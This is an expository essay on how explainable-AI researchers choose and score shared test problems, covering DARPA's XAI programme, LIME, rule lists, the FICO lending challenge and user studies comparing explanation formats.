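# Choosing challenge problems for explainable AI research

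## Explanation methods and the problems they are tested on

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to their users. It develops explanation methods, which are techniques that give an account of why a system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. The word "explanation" has a broad sense here. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Under this definition, an explanation need not be correct or understandable to anyone.

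Researchers test explanation methods on test problems, specific tasks with data, a model to train and a person who has to make a decision. The choice of problem largely determines what the test can reveal. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, asked bidders for a new research programme to propose problems that could serve more than one explanation method. Much of the field's vocabulary for testing explanations comes from that programme.

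### Why learned models are opaque

Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that a person could more or less read. They could print a trace of their steps, which became the basis for an explanation. According to DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), these systems cost too much to build and proved too brittle for the real world. In a brief history of them, David Gunning, who managed DARPA's XAI programme, and David Aha recall that a summary of a system's inner workings often fell short of what users needed (*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019).

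Machine learning replaced the hand-written symbols with internal representations built by the learning procedure. A neural network, for example, passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the numerical weights between the units until the outputs match the training examples. Nothing in that process ties a weight to a named concept, so an engineer can inspect every weight in the network and still not know why it labelled a photograph "wolf".

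DARPA also assumed that more accurate models are harder to explain. It placed deep neural networks at one extreme, as the most accurate and hardest to explain, and decision trees at the other. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed bidders a chart of this trade-off, but nobody had measured it, and the chart's explainability scale is labelled "notional".

### What an explanation is for

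DARPA had two users in mind. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches large collections of video, images and records and recommends items for attention. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the software can get worse as new data becomes less like its training data. The analyst has to decide which items deserve more work and which to report as evidence, and so mostly needs to know why the software picked an item. The other user is an operator who tests a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and must decide how and when to rely on it in later missions, some of them under conditions its designers never planned for. This operator needs to know when the system will fail.

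Choosing between classifiers by test accuracy alone can favor the one that does worse on new data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94.0% right on held-out posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% on separately gathered web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would get half. Part of the problem was the message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The researchers then removed many such accidental features and trained a second version, which scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

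### Three strategies

DARPA's call sketched three strategies for making models explainable and named example methods for each, with the caveat that none was a complete solution.

Deep explanation means modifying a neural network so that it learns features a person can recognise, or training a second network to put a decision into words. Hendricks, Akata and Rohrbach (2016) took the second approach in *Generating Visual Explanations*. Their system classifies photographs of birds by species and then writes a sentence to justify the label. They wanted the sentence to fit both the picture and the species, unlike a description, which depends only on the picture, or a definition, which depends only on the species. They fed the predicted species into the sentence generator along with the image, and added a training signal that rewards whole sentences for picking out the right species. "Black" and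 "red eye" each fit many birds, but a sentence about an all-black bird with a bright red eye points to the Bronzed Cowbird. Training encourages sentences that are true of the picture and typical of the species, but it does not require them to name the features that the classifier relied on.

Interpretable models avoid that gap, because the model is its own explanation. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that produces a short ordered list of if-then rules. An invented list for stroke risk might read: if the patient has had a stroke before, the risk is high; otherwise, if the patient is over 75, it is moderate; otherwise, it is low. The user reads down to the first condition that holds, and that line gives the prediction. To build a list, the method takes many candidate rules mined from the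 data and assigns probabilities to different orderings of them, with a built-in preference for lists with few rules and few conditions per rule.

Letham and colleagues report accuracy on par with the top algorithms of the time, and better than CHADS2, a score doctors use to estimate stroke risk. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, at least for tabular medical records. Ribeiro and colleagues point out, however, that a model with five or ten features is unsuitable for text.

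Model induction treats the finished model as a black box and learns a simpler stand-in by experiment. DARPA's example was LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, which explains one prediction at a time. Suppose that a model has labelled a photograph "wolf". LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, greying out a random selection of patches in each. It runs every copy through the model and records the probability of "wolf". Then it fits a simple weighted sum, g, to those results by minimising

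Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, and z′ is a string of ones and zeros that marks which patches the copy still contains. The factor π(z) is smaller for copies that are less like the original, so the fit is closest around the original photograph. Capping how many patches can have a nonzero weight (ten, in one of their image examples) keeps the result readable.

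The fitted weights are the explanation, and the user sees the patches with the highest weights for "wolf" and the rest of the picture in grey. Researchers call this a feature attribution. It scores each part of the input by its influence on the output, often as a heat map. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so it can work with any classifier. But the fitted model approximates the classifier only near that one input, and some labels cannot be explained by patches. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, it is responding to the tone of the whole picture and not to any particular patch.

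A user may therefore get a sentence, a rule list, a heat map or another kind of explanation. Gunning and Aha describe a Rutgers University team that explained a model by selecting training examples that would teach a person how it decides, and a Charles River Analytics team that composed narratives explaining causes and effects step by step. These outputs have no common unit of measurement, since counting rules, for example, works for a list but not for a heat map. All of them are meant for a reader with a decision to make, and DARPA included that reader in its description of a test problem.

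### The parts of a test problem

DARPA required bidders to specify the data or simulator, the function that the model should learn, the type of explanation it would give, and the user decision that the explanation should support. It fixed two broad classes of problem, which it called challenge problem areas: data analytics for analysts and autonomy for operators. Gunning illustrated data analytics with a scene of two trucks at a loading site and autonomy with simulated drone missions.

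| Part | Data analytics: the trucks | Autonomy: the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Data or simulator | Images and video, together with structured records | ArduPilot, software that flies a simulated drone |
| Function to learn | Classify events, such as "two trucks performing a loading activity" | Choose actions over the course of a mission |
| Explanation | Why the system did or did not recommend an item | Why the system behaved as it did, in a review after the mission |
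| User decision | Which items to report or pursue, and which to dismiss as false alarms | Which future tasks to delegate to the system |

The top two rows would be enough for an ordinary machine learning benchmark, which measures only how often the model is right, but testing explanations also requires the bottom two. Changing only the last row gives a different problem. If the analyst's supervisor has to decide whether to keep the classifier, an explanation of one truck scene is of little use, and the supervisor needs an account of where the classifier goes wrong. DARPA also wanted data problems in which the explanation would not be obvious from the video alone. An analyst who can already see two trucks being loaded learns nothing from a system that points at the trucks.

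### Measuring what an explanation achieves

Gunning and Aha measure model performance separately from explanation effectiveness. Model performance covers measures such as the share of events that the model classifies correctly. Explanation effectiveness is measured mainly by the user's satisfaction, mental model, task performance and appropriate trust. DARPA's original list also included the ability to find and correct the system's errors, as extra credit.

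Psychologists at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and their partners worked out how to take these measurements in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) and a revised article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). Satisfaction, the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system, is the easiest to measure. *Measures for explainable AI* supplies seven statements for users to rate on a five-point scale, but cautions that people can feel satisfied while their understanding is piecemeal or wrong.

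A mental model is the user's actual understanding of the system. Researchers can probe it with a prediction task, in which the user sees a new case, predicts what the system will do, and gives a confidence rating and a reason. Task performance is how well the user and the system do the job together. Appropriate trust means relying on the system when, and only when, it deserves it, so an explanation that lowers trust may be a success.

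In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier in effect learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Ten students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow. After the students had seen LIME's explanations for the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without the explanations, so the second look may account for some of the increase from 12 to 25, though probably not most of it.

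The explanation in that experiment was good even though the model was bad, so a score for one cannot replace a score for the other. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output. A system can be right about the trucks and still explain its answer falsely. An accurate explanation can also fail its user if it is so detailed that only the system's developers can follow it.

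An evaluator who measures only users' satisfaction, or only their performance, cannot reliably infer the other user measures. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesised in 2018 that good, satisfying explanations produce a good mental model, which in turn produces appropriate trust and good performance. The 2023 article cites studies that do not fit this hypothesis. In one older study, people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. In another, drawing adequate diagrams of a system did not make people better at predicting its behaviour.

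### The DARPA programme

DARPA conceived the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page lists two aims: to produce more explainable models without giving up prediction accuracy, and to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Eleven developer teams from universities and companies each built an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. Five teams worked on data analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida institute, worked on the psychology of explanation. The evaluator was the Naval Research Laboratory, a government body with no explanation method of its own in the programme.

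In the first phase, the developers picked their own test problems, and Gunning and Aha list a wide range of them. Charles River Analytics worked on detecting pedestrians and on the Atari game Amidar. The University of Texas at Dallas worked on recognising activities in cooking videos, Texas A&M University used posts from Twitter and Facebook, and Oregon State University built its own strategy game, designed to support explanation. A team that picks its own problem can fit it closely to what its method does well. Under DARPA's call, the evaluator would define common problems for the second phase with the developers' help. Any programme of this kind has to decide who should choose the problem and how many methods it should serve.

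## What makes a test problem general enough

In DARPA's call of August 2016, Gunning asked for test problems "sufficiently general and compelling to be useful for multiple XAI approaches", so that the programme would not have a separate problem tailored to each project. An approach could be any of the three strategies for making models explainable, a combination of them, or something completely different.

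### DARPA's rule

The rule had a practical purpose, since the number and nature of the common problems for the second phase would depend on what the selected teams had proposed. Each team's own problem could therefore become the starting point for a common one. The day after DARPA posted the call, Gunning also suggested that bidders consider problems that might grow into an open, international competition.

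Bidders wanted to know how closely their problems had to match DARPA's examples. The reply is answer 37 in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016). DARPA preferred problems like its own but did not insist on them, and it listed the properties it wanted in order of priority:

1. The problem is creative and compelling, and would be among the most productive drivers of XAI research.
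2. It belongs to data analytics, autonomy or both.
3. Its data or simulator closely match DARPA's own examples.

DARPA gave the highest priority to choosing productive problems and the lowest to matching its own examples. Its other answers said it would accept autonomous cars instead of drones, problems with no connection to defence and, if the bidder made a compelling case, speech recordings without video.

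The ranking does not include generality. DARPA repeated the generality rule just above the list, but did not say how many approaches a problem had to serve, or whether a bidder should propose the most productive problem if it suited only one.

### The argument for general problems

DARPA gave its aim, which was to avoid a tailored problem for every project, but not a full argument for it. The argument needs four premises:

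1. A research programme wants to know which explanation methods work, and for what.
2. Separate problems, one for each method, cannot show this.
3. Some problems admit several methods on equal terms.
4. Results on those problems carry over to real uses.

The first premise fits DARPA's plan. Gunning wanted to fund a variety of techniques to give later developers a range of design options, and those developers would need to know how the options compare. The second premise holds to the extent that a good score might only reflect an easy problem. The fourth is doubtful wherever the real users or data differ from those in the test.

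The third premise needs checking, even though any two methods for images can run on the same photographs. Explanation methods differ in the models they work with, what they show the user and the decisions they help with. If no problem can accommodate these differences, a shared problem will be tailored to one team's work, and the other teams will have to use it anyway.

### Four senses of "general"

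A problem can be general in at least four ways. It can allow different types of model, so that one team can use a neural network and another a rule list. It can allow different forms of explanation, such as heat maps, rules, sentences and past examples. It can support different user decisions. For example, the same loan data can be used to help a bank officer decide whether to approve an application and to help an applicant decide what to change. Finally, it can be representative, meaning that methods that do well on it tend to do well on other tasks.

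A problem can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose an evaluator gives every team the same trained network and lets them explain it however they like. The problem is open to heat maps, sentences and examples, but a team using Bayesian Rule Lists cannot enter, because its rule list is itself the model, not an explanation of someone else's. Another evaluator might let teams train any model but require a heat map from each, which allows many models but only one form of explanation. A large archive of surveillance video could represent an analyst's work very well and still be useless to a team whose method needs named features, such as age or blood pressure.

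One model can yield explanations in more than one form. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool that extracts rules from an ensemble (a model that combines many smaller ones) and also computes feature attributions for it with three methods, including LIME. The tool counts how often each range of a feature's values occurs in the rules for a given class and displays these counts with the attribution scores, so that a user can see where the explanations agree. The comparison works because rules and attributions both refer to the model's features. An explanation in the form of a past case or a written sentence would be much harder to fit into such a display. To include those forms in a comparison, the evaluator has to look at what the user does with the explanation.

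### An example: sorting flagged reports

Suppose an analyst reviews items flagged by a classifier. Each item is a short video clip with a written report and a record of the time and place. The classifier has flagged one item as two trucks loading cargo, and the analyst must either pursue it or dismiss it as a false alarm. Three teams want to enter: one makes heat maps, one learns rule lists and one retrieves past examples.

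The heat map team has the easiest start because LIME can score both the patches of a video frame and the words of the report. The analyst then sees which ones counted most towards "loading".

The rule list team cannot write readable rules about raw pixels. It needs named facts, such as "two trucks present" or "report mentions cargo", and some of these must come from other software that detects objects in the video. DARPA would have allowed this within limits, since it accepted a reasonable amount of background knowledge and pre-processing but wanted to avoid a lot of manual knowledge engineering. An evaluator could also supply the same named facts to every team. But the rules explain only what happens after detection. If the list cites a crane that isn't in the clip, the analyst can trace the mistake to the detector but can't tell why it happened.

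The third team shows the analyst the past items that the model treats as most similar, along with what each turned out to be. If the new clip resembles three old false alarms, the analyst has a reason to dismiss it. The team needs an archive of resolved items that the analyst is allowed to see, so it might be unable to take part if the training data is private or classified.

All three teams can enter, then, with some help from the evaluator, who now has to choose a score. Suppose that the evaluator chooses pixel overlap. A person draws a box around the trucks, and the score compares the pixels in the box, T, with the pixels that the explanation highlights, E:

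overlap = |E ∩ T| / |E ∪ T|

The overlap is the number of pixels in both the box and the highlighted part of the heat map, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the box contains 1,000 pixels and the heat map highlights 800, of which 600 lie inside the box, the overlap is 600 / 1,200, or 0.5. A rule list highlights no pixels, so it gets zero however much it helps the analyst. The retrieved examples also get zero, because they are other clips. The score also leaves out part of the heat map team's explanation, because the highlighted words in the report have no pixels.

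| Explanation | What the team needs | Pixel overlap | Analyst's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The video and the text | Scores the video part only | Scores it |
| Rule list | Named facts about each clip | Shuts it out | Scores it |
| Retrieved examples | An archive of resolved items | Shuts it out | Scores it |

One score allows three forms of explanation and the other allows only one, even though the data, the function and the user decision are the same. Scoring by how often analysts make the right decision does not restrict the form of explanation. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the results will be scored to judge whether a problem is general.

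### The FICO challenge

The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a public contest held in 2018, tested much of this in practice. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the most widely used consumer credit score in the United States, ran it with Google and academics from five universities. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data came from about 10,000 anonymised applications by homeowners for a line of credit secured on their homes, each with 23 features from credit records. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments in the 24 months after opening the account.

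The organisers' descriptions of the contest suggested two different goals. Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* reported a call for a new, "more transparent" algorithm. The announcement that Data Science Central reposted asked for both accuracy and explainability, but described the explanations as written accounts of how a trained model works, such as which variables matter most. A team could reasonably conclude that it should train whatever model predicted best and explain it afterwards. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), by a team led from Duke University, points out that FICO's guidelines asked for explanations of the model but not necessarily for a model that people could understand as a whole.

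They built one anyway, a model that sorts the 23 features into ten groups and awards points within each group. An applicant whose "external risk estimate" is 63 or less gets 1.799 points towards default, one with 64 to 70 gets 1.017, and one with 81 or more loses 1.094. An S-shaped function turns each group's total into a probability of default. The model then weights and combines the ten probabilities and applies another S-shaped function to get the overall risk. FICO wanted the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain features increased, and the team guaranteed this by forbidding negative weights on the steps of the points scale.

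A user can follow the whole calculation on screen. The team also offered shorter explanations of single predictions, using the factors that contributed most, similar past cases, and rules that summarise the model's behaviour. One rule covers 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and high revolving debt, all of whom the model rates as high risk. So one entry to a single problem contained several forms of explanation.

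In the team's tests, the model was as accurate as other common types, including neural networks. Chen and colleagues had expected this, because every feature in FICO's data already meant something to a person and the algorithm did not have to construct its own representation. They also thought rules were not natural for data with so many numerical features.

According to *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), the winning entry consisted of two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best models of any kind. DQIndia's *FICO Announces Winners of Inaugural xML Challenge* names the winners as Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei of IBM Research, who received $5,000. A New York University team came second, and the Duke team received a separate FICO Recognition Award for exceeding expectations. At least two of the three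 honoured entries were therefore models a person could read directly, although the contest's announcement emphasised explaining trained models.

Both teams could enter because FICO gave out data. If it had given out a trained neural network and asked for explanations of it, neither entry would have been possible, and nobody would have learned that two rules come within about two percentage points of the best model. Cynthia Rudin, a member of the Duke team, makes this point more generally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether a person will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences has similar error rates. If a contest accepted only explanations of COMPAS, nobody could enter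 those three rules and show that COMPAS is unnecessary.

FICO based the first prize on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's predictions, and on how long the data scientist took to go through them. Arya and colleagues, citing a FICO presentation, add that the data scientists had to predict the model's output from the explanations. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their time for 30%.

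That score works for a rule, a list of factors, a similar case or a paragraph of text, but it can favor simpler models. Two short rules are the entire model, so someone who reads them can work out the output exactly in seconds. Someone who sees only the main factors behind a neural network's prediction has to guess how they add up. A team can therefore gain on both parts of the score by simplifying its model. That is a fair reward when a lender's staff must be able to anticipate the model. But a loan officer who has to judge whether the model is wrong about one applicant needs something else, which the score does not measure. FICO never disclosed the teams' scores, and Arya and colleagues work at IBM Research, the winners' employer. The contest is good evidence that readable models could compete on this problem, but it does not show how much better they were.

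The data could support more than one decision. Arya and colleagues built a loan application demonstration that gives three kinds of user different explanation methods. They note that a rejected applicant wants to know the reasons and how to reverse the decision, while a regulator wants to know whether the whole system complies with the law. FICO scored the explanations with data scientists as the only readers.

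The challenge's main weakness is that it represents other tasks poorly. Readable models did well on it, but its 23 features were already readable. Video has no such features until someone builds a detector for them, so the result is a poor guide to which team would win in the flagged-clips example.

### Comparing heat maps with prototypes

A general problem is harder to create for images. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed a test to compare different forms of explanation on images. They observed that existing automatic measures focus on heat maps and do not apply to other kinds of explanation. They tested four methods on the same task, using photographs of birds.

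Two of the methods produce heat maps. GradCAM makes one for an already trained network, while BagNet is itself a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image and displays it. The other two use prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that the model has selected as typical. ProtoPNet compares parts of the new photograph with each species' prototypes and adds up the similarities. ProtoTree puts its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the patch is present.

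In the main task, participants saw a photograph with four candidate predictions and an explanation for each, and had to pick the correct prediction. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that knowledge of birds would not help. In a second task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. Fifty people recruited online took part in each study.

| Method | Form | Picked the correct prediction (chance: 25%) | Accepted a wrong prediction | Average time |
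|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Heat map | 71.2% | 67.2% | 6.9 min |
| BagNet | Heat map | 45.6% | 57.6% | 6.6 min |
| ProtoPNet | Prototypes | 54.5% | 53.6% | 13.6 min |
| ProtoTree | Prototypes in a tree | 33.8% | 62.8% | 10.4 min |

The figures for picking the correct prediction come from photographs that the model had classified correctly. On photographs it had misclassified, the accuracy of participants using GradCAM fell to 26.4%, about the level of guessing.

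GradCAM's heat maps gave the best results of the four methods when people chose among four candidates. But people who saw a single heat map accepted two thirds of the model's mistakes, the worst result on that task. People who used ProtoPNet accepted the fewest. Both tasks used the same photographs and explanation methods, so a ranking of the four methods means little unless we know the user's task.

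Kim and colleagues also checked whether pixel overlap and two similar measures could replace tests with people. How well a GradCAM heat map located the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the prediction, and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the main task. In this experiment, overlap would have been a poor way to score even heat maps, the only form of explanation it applies to.

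It is harder to tell whether the four methods were compared fairly. A full ProtoPNet explanation includes ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, similarity scores and weights. Kim and colleagues kept the matches between prototypes and image regions and removed most of the rest. The ProtoTree model had 511 decision nodes, which proved overwhelming in pilot studies, so the researchers showed participants the model's path through the tree and asked them to make only the last two decisions. Two yes-or-no decisions lead to one of four species, so the chance of guessing right is still 25%, but checking for two patches is a different task from comparing four heat maps.

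*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises these changes. HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides the values that show how strongly each one matched, which is contrary to how many prototype models work. The paper promotes a rival test, so its criticism is not neutral, but its complaint about the hidden values is serious because ProtoPNet decides by adding weighted similarity scores, and a reader who cannot see the scores cannot follow the addition. However, Kim and colleagues had evidence from their pilots that people could not cope with everything at once, and they tried to show each method in a favourable light. Evaluators who want ordinary users as participants will often have to choose between a complete explanation and one that the participants can use.

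*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) used similar material but showed its 24 participants mock-ups of heat map, concept and prototype explanations for bird photographs. Each type came in four styles of presentation, from a static picture to one in which users could edit the photograph. Mock-ups make it easier to treat every form of explanation alike, but they are less useful for finding out what happens when a working model produces a tree with 511 nodes.

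### Fixing the decision and leaving the form open

A test problem may test less as it becomes more general. "Help people understand this classifier," for example, allows any model, any form of explanation and any user, so almost any result would count as success. If one team reported that its users were satisfied and another that its users predicted the model's outputs well, the evaluator would have no way to choose between them.

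A problem can be open in only some respects. An evaluator can specify what the user must decide and leave the form of explanation open. For example, "Decide within a minute whether to pursue this clip" is a specific task with right and wrong answers, and teams that explain with heat maps, rules or past examples can all attempt it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) turns this idea into a measurement by defining an explanation's behavioural value as the average accuracy of people's decisions with the explanation minus their average accuracy without it. The paper applies the measure to experiments in which people tried to detect deceptive text using similar examples, LIME heat maps, or fake heat maps that highlighted words at random. The fake heat maps serve as a control, because if they help as much as the real ones, the benefit does not come from what the real ones reveal about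 the model. Since the task is the same throughout, the evaluator can directly compare the gain from an example with the gain from a heat map.

The evaluator should build the test problem around a decision someone has to make rather than a question about the model. Arya and colleagues worked with a financial institution that wanted answers to four questions about its models. One was which features could be changed minimally to alter a decision, and for this they used methods that find small changes to the input. Another was whether similar inputs produce the same decision, and for this they used a method that retrieves examples. A test problem built on either question would have chosen the form of explanation in advance. A rejected loan applicant's decision about what to do before applying again allows more forms, because the applicant might use a list of small changes, the example of a similar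 person who got the loan, or the bank's rule.

Even a well-chosen decision will suit some forms of explanation better than others. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people to compare two kinds of explanation for the behaviour of automated homes. People preferred a plain statement of the cause when they were short of time, and an account of what would have led to a different outcome when they wanted to fix a problem. The results are what one would expect, though the sample is small and the comparison measured preference rather than performance.

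Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied how people use rules, numerical weights and a combination of the two. Counterfactual tasks, which involve a changed case, were harder than forward tasks, which start from a given case. People found rules from decision trees harder to recall and apply than weights, and how much an explanation helped depended on the data. Rules won FICO's contest, but there were only two rules and the readers were data scientists. Neither result supports a general ranking of rules and weights.

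A test problem can put teams on equal terms by giving them all the same cases, decision, score and kind of user, though it cannot give them equal chances of winning. For the second phase of its program, DARPA planned to use people with average expertise in the subject and no specialist knowledge of AI, and not to compare levels of expertise. Under these conditions, a team loses fairly if its explanations do not help with the decision, and the evaluator learns something about what the method is useful for. Finding its other uses requires another problem with a different decision.

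On this understanding, the third premise holds, though only roughly when an evaluator must simplify one team's explanations more than another's. DARPA's four-part description of a test problem also has to change. When a problem is meant for several methods, the evaluator has to leave the type of explanation blank and let each team fill it in.

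## What a shared problem lets an evaluator compare

A team that tests its explanation method on its own problem can show that the method helped there, so the second premise of the argument for general problems, that giving each method a separate problem cannot show which methods work and for what, is too strong. Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, ran such a test for the Charles River Analytics team, whose problem was detecting pedestrians. The narrative explanations increased the 22 participants' trust in the system and acceptance of it, but did not make them better at predicting its output. A later developer can learn from this that narrative explanations may raise trust without a measurable gain in understanding, but not whether heat maps or retrieved examples would have done better on the same problem.

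Many explanation methods have had less testing than that. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 606 papers published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. One in three of these evaluated the method only by anecdote, showing a few explanations that looked reasonable. Only one in five tested it with users. Anecdotes are weak evidence even when nobody has picked the best examples, because some heat maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the model. Someone who sees the outline of a dog may well mistake it for the model's reason for answering "dog".

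Direct comparisons of explanation methods are rare, even among studies with users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 55 studies that used a single explanation method, 23 that combined several in one system, and only four that compared methods.

### What changes along with the method

When two teams test on different problems, their results differ for reasons unrelated to their methods, such as how much room there is for improvement. People who already predict a model's output correctly 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points, however good the explanation is.

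The users may differ too. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a survey in which people were shown an animal photograph with up to six explanations, not labelled by method, and could choose up to two as the best. People with experience of explanation methods leaned towards ProtoPNet, which explains with prototypes, while people without it preferred ACE, which explains with groups of similar image patches. If one team recruited engineers and the other recruited members of the public, ProtoPNet could do better in the first study and ACE in the second.

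The base model, the model being explained, also affects the result. Nauta and colleagues quote an earlier finding that the quality of a heat map depends on the classifier's performance as well as on the method that draws it. A classifier trained on too few photographs may rely on irrelevant patches, and an accurate heat map of it will look like a bad explanation. Two teams could use the same method and get very different reactions from users because one had better training data.

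Teams also choose their own measures, so one may report satisfaction and another prediction accuracy. And they choose the problem, usually with some idea of where their method will do well. This is reasonable when a team is developing a method, but it makes the results hard to compare. It can even produce an apparent gain where none exists. Suppose a team tries a useless method on five problems, and the measured gain on each has a standard error of four percentage points. On average, the best of the five results will show a gain of about 4.7 points. If the team publishes only that one, readers cannot tell it from a real effect.

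An evaluator could address some of this without a shared problem by giving every team the same kind of users and the same measure, and by requiring each team to name its problem in advance. That would help, but the evaluator still could not rank the methods.

### Two methods on two problems

In an example with invented numbers, two teams measure how often users correctly predict a model's output before and after they get explanations. Method A raises this rate from 60% to 72% on problem 1. Method B raises it from 80% to 88% on problem 2.

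A's gain is 12 percentage points and B's is 8, so A seems better. But B's users had less room to improve. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of errors that each method removed:

share of errors removed = (after − before) / (100 − before)

A removed 12/40 of the errors, or 30%, and B removed 8/20, or 40%, so now B seems better. Both calculations are sensible. The gain in points measures how many more predictions people get right, while the share of errors removed measures how far the method went towards perfect accuracy. They can't settle which method is better because nobody knows what A would have done on problem 2, or B on problem 1.

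Now suppose the evaluator has both teams attempt both problems:

| | Problem 1 (users start at 60%) | Problem 2 (users start at 80%) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12 points (30% of errors) | 5 points (25% of errors) | 8.5 points |
| Method B | 9 points (22.5% of errors) | 8 points (40% of errors) | 8.5 points |

Method A does better on problem 1 and method B does better on problem 2, whether the evaluator counts points or errors. Within a problem, the two calculations must agree on which method is better, because both methods start from the same accuracy. Evaluators who compare methods on a shared problem therefore don't have to settle how to count.

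The comparison doesn't produce an overall winner, though. An evaluator who had used only problem 1 would have recommended A for everything, while one who had used only problem 2 would have recommended B. Averaging the two problems doesn't help much either, because the result depends on how the evaluator counts improvement. The average gains are equal, but the average share of errors removed is 27.5% for A and about 31% for B. Information about how people will use the methods can break the tie. If 70% of the expected uses resemble problem 1, the weighted gain is 9.9 points for A and 8.7 for B.

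The second premise is therefore right about rankings. Separate problems leave half of the table empty, and statistical adjustment of the other half can't reliably fill it in. But one shared problem gives a ranking only for that problem. If a programme is also meant to show what each method is good for, it needs at least two shared problems, and they should differ in ways that matter to later users.

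### Common tasks in speech and language research

DARPA had used shared problems successfully long before its explainable AI programme. Church and Hestness (2019) recount in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that funding went into a long slump after an AI boom, and that Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, revived it in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. They think no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Until then, groups working on language had often compared a system only with its own earlier versions, if they measured it at all.

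Liberman's *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* describes a method that researchers call the common task. Research groups share training data and compete openly for the best score on a formal quantitative measure. A neutral body usually keeps the test data hidden and does the scoring. Liberman credits the method with three decades of steady improvement in language technology. Computers and datasets were also growing over that period, so the historical record can't isolate the method's effect, but researchers could at least see which approaches were improving.

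Speech recognition suited this method because people mostly agree on which words a speaker said. The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

If the speaker says "two trucks are at the gate" and the system writes "two trucks at a gate", it has dropped one word and replaced another. That is two errors in six words, an error rate of 33%. Every team can calculate this rate the same way, however its system works.

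Text retrieval needed more human judgement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started the Text Retrieval Conference in 1992. Teams search the same collection of documents for the same topics, and assessors decide which of the retrieved documents are relevant. Assessors can disagree about relevance, but researchers can reuse their judgements to score other systems.

A speech recognition team can test a small change to its system overnight by scoring the output against an old transcript. Explanations have no agreed score like this, because there is no correct answer to compare them with unless a test's builder has planted the fact that the explanation should reveal. Evaluators can score users' decisions instead, but this is expensive because they have to recruit new users for each new explanation.

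Other research on language also started without an obvious score. Sundheim (1992), in *Message Understanding*, points out that understanding a message, unlike translating one, has no well-defined output. DARPA-sponsored research in the 1980s gave it one by turning the task into information extraction. Systems had to extract who did what, where and when from naval messages and later from news articles, and an evaluator could compare the results with a list of correct answers. The field gave up measuring understanding in general and measured something narrower that everyone could check. Scoring a particular user decision is a similar compromise, and evaluators have to convince the teams that the decision is a fair test of whether explanations serve their purpose.

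### Several explanation methods on one task

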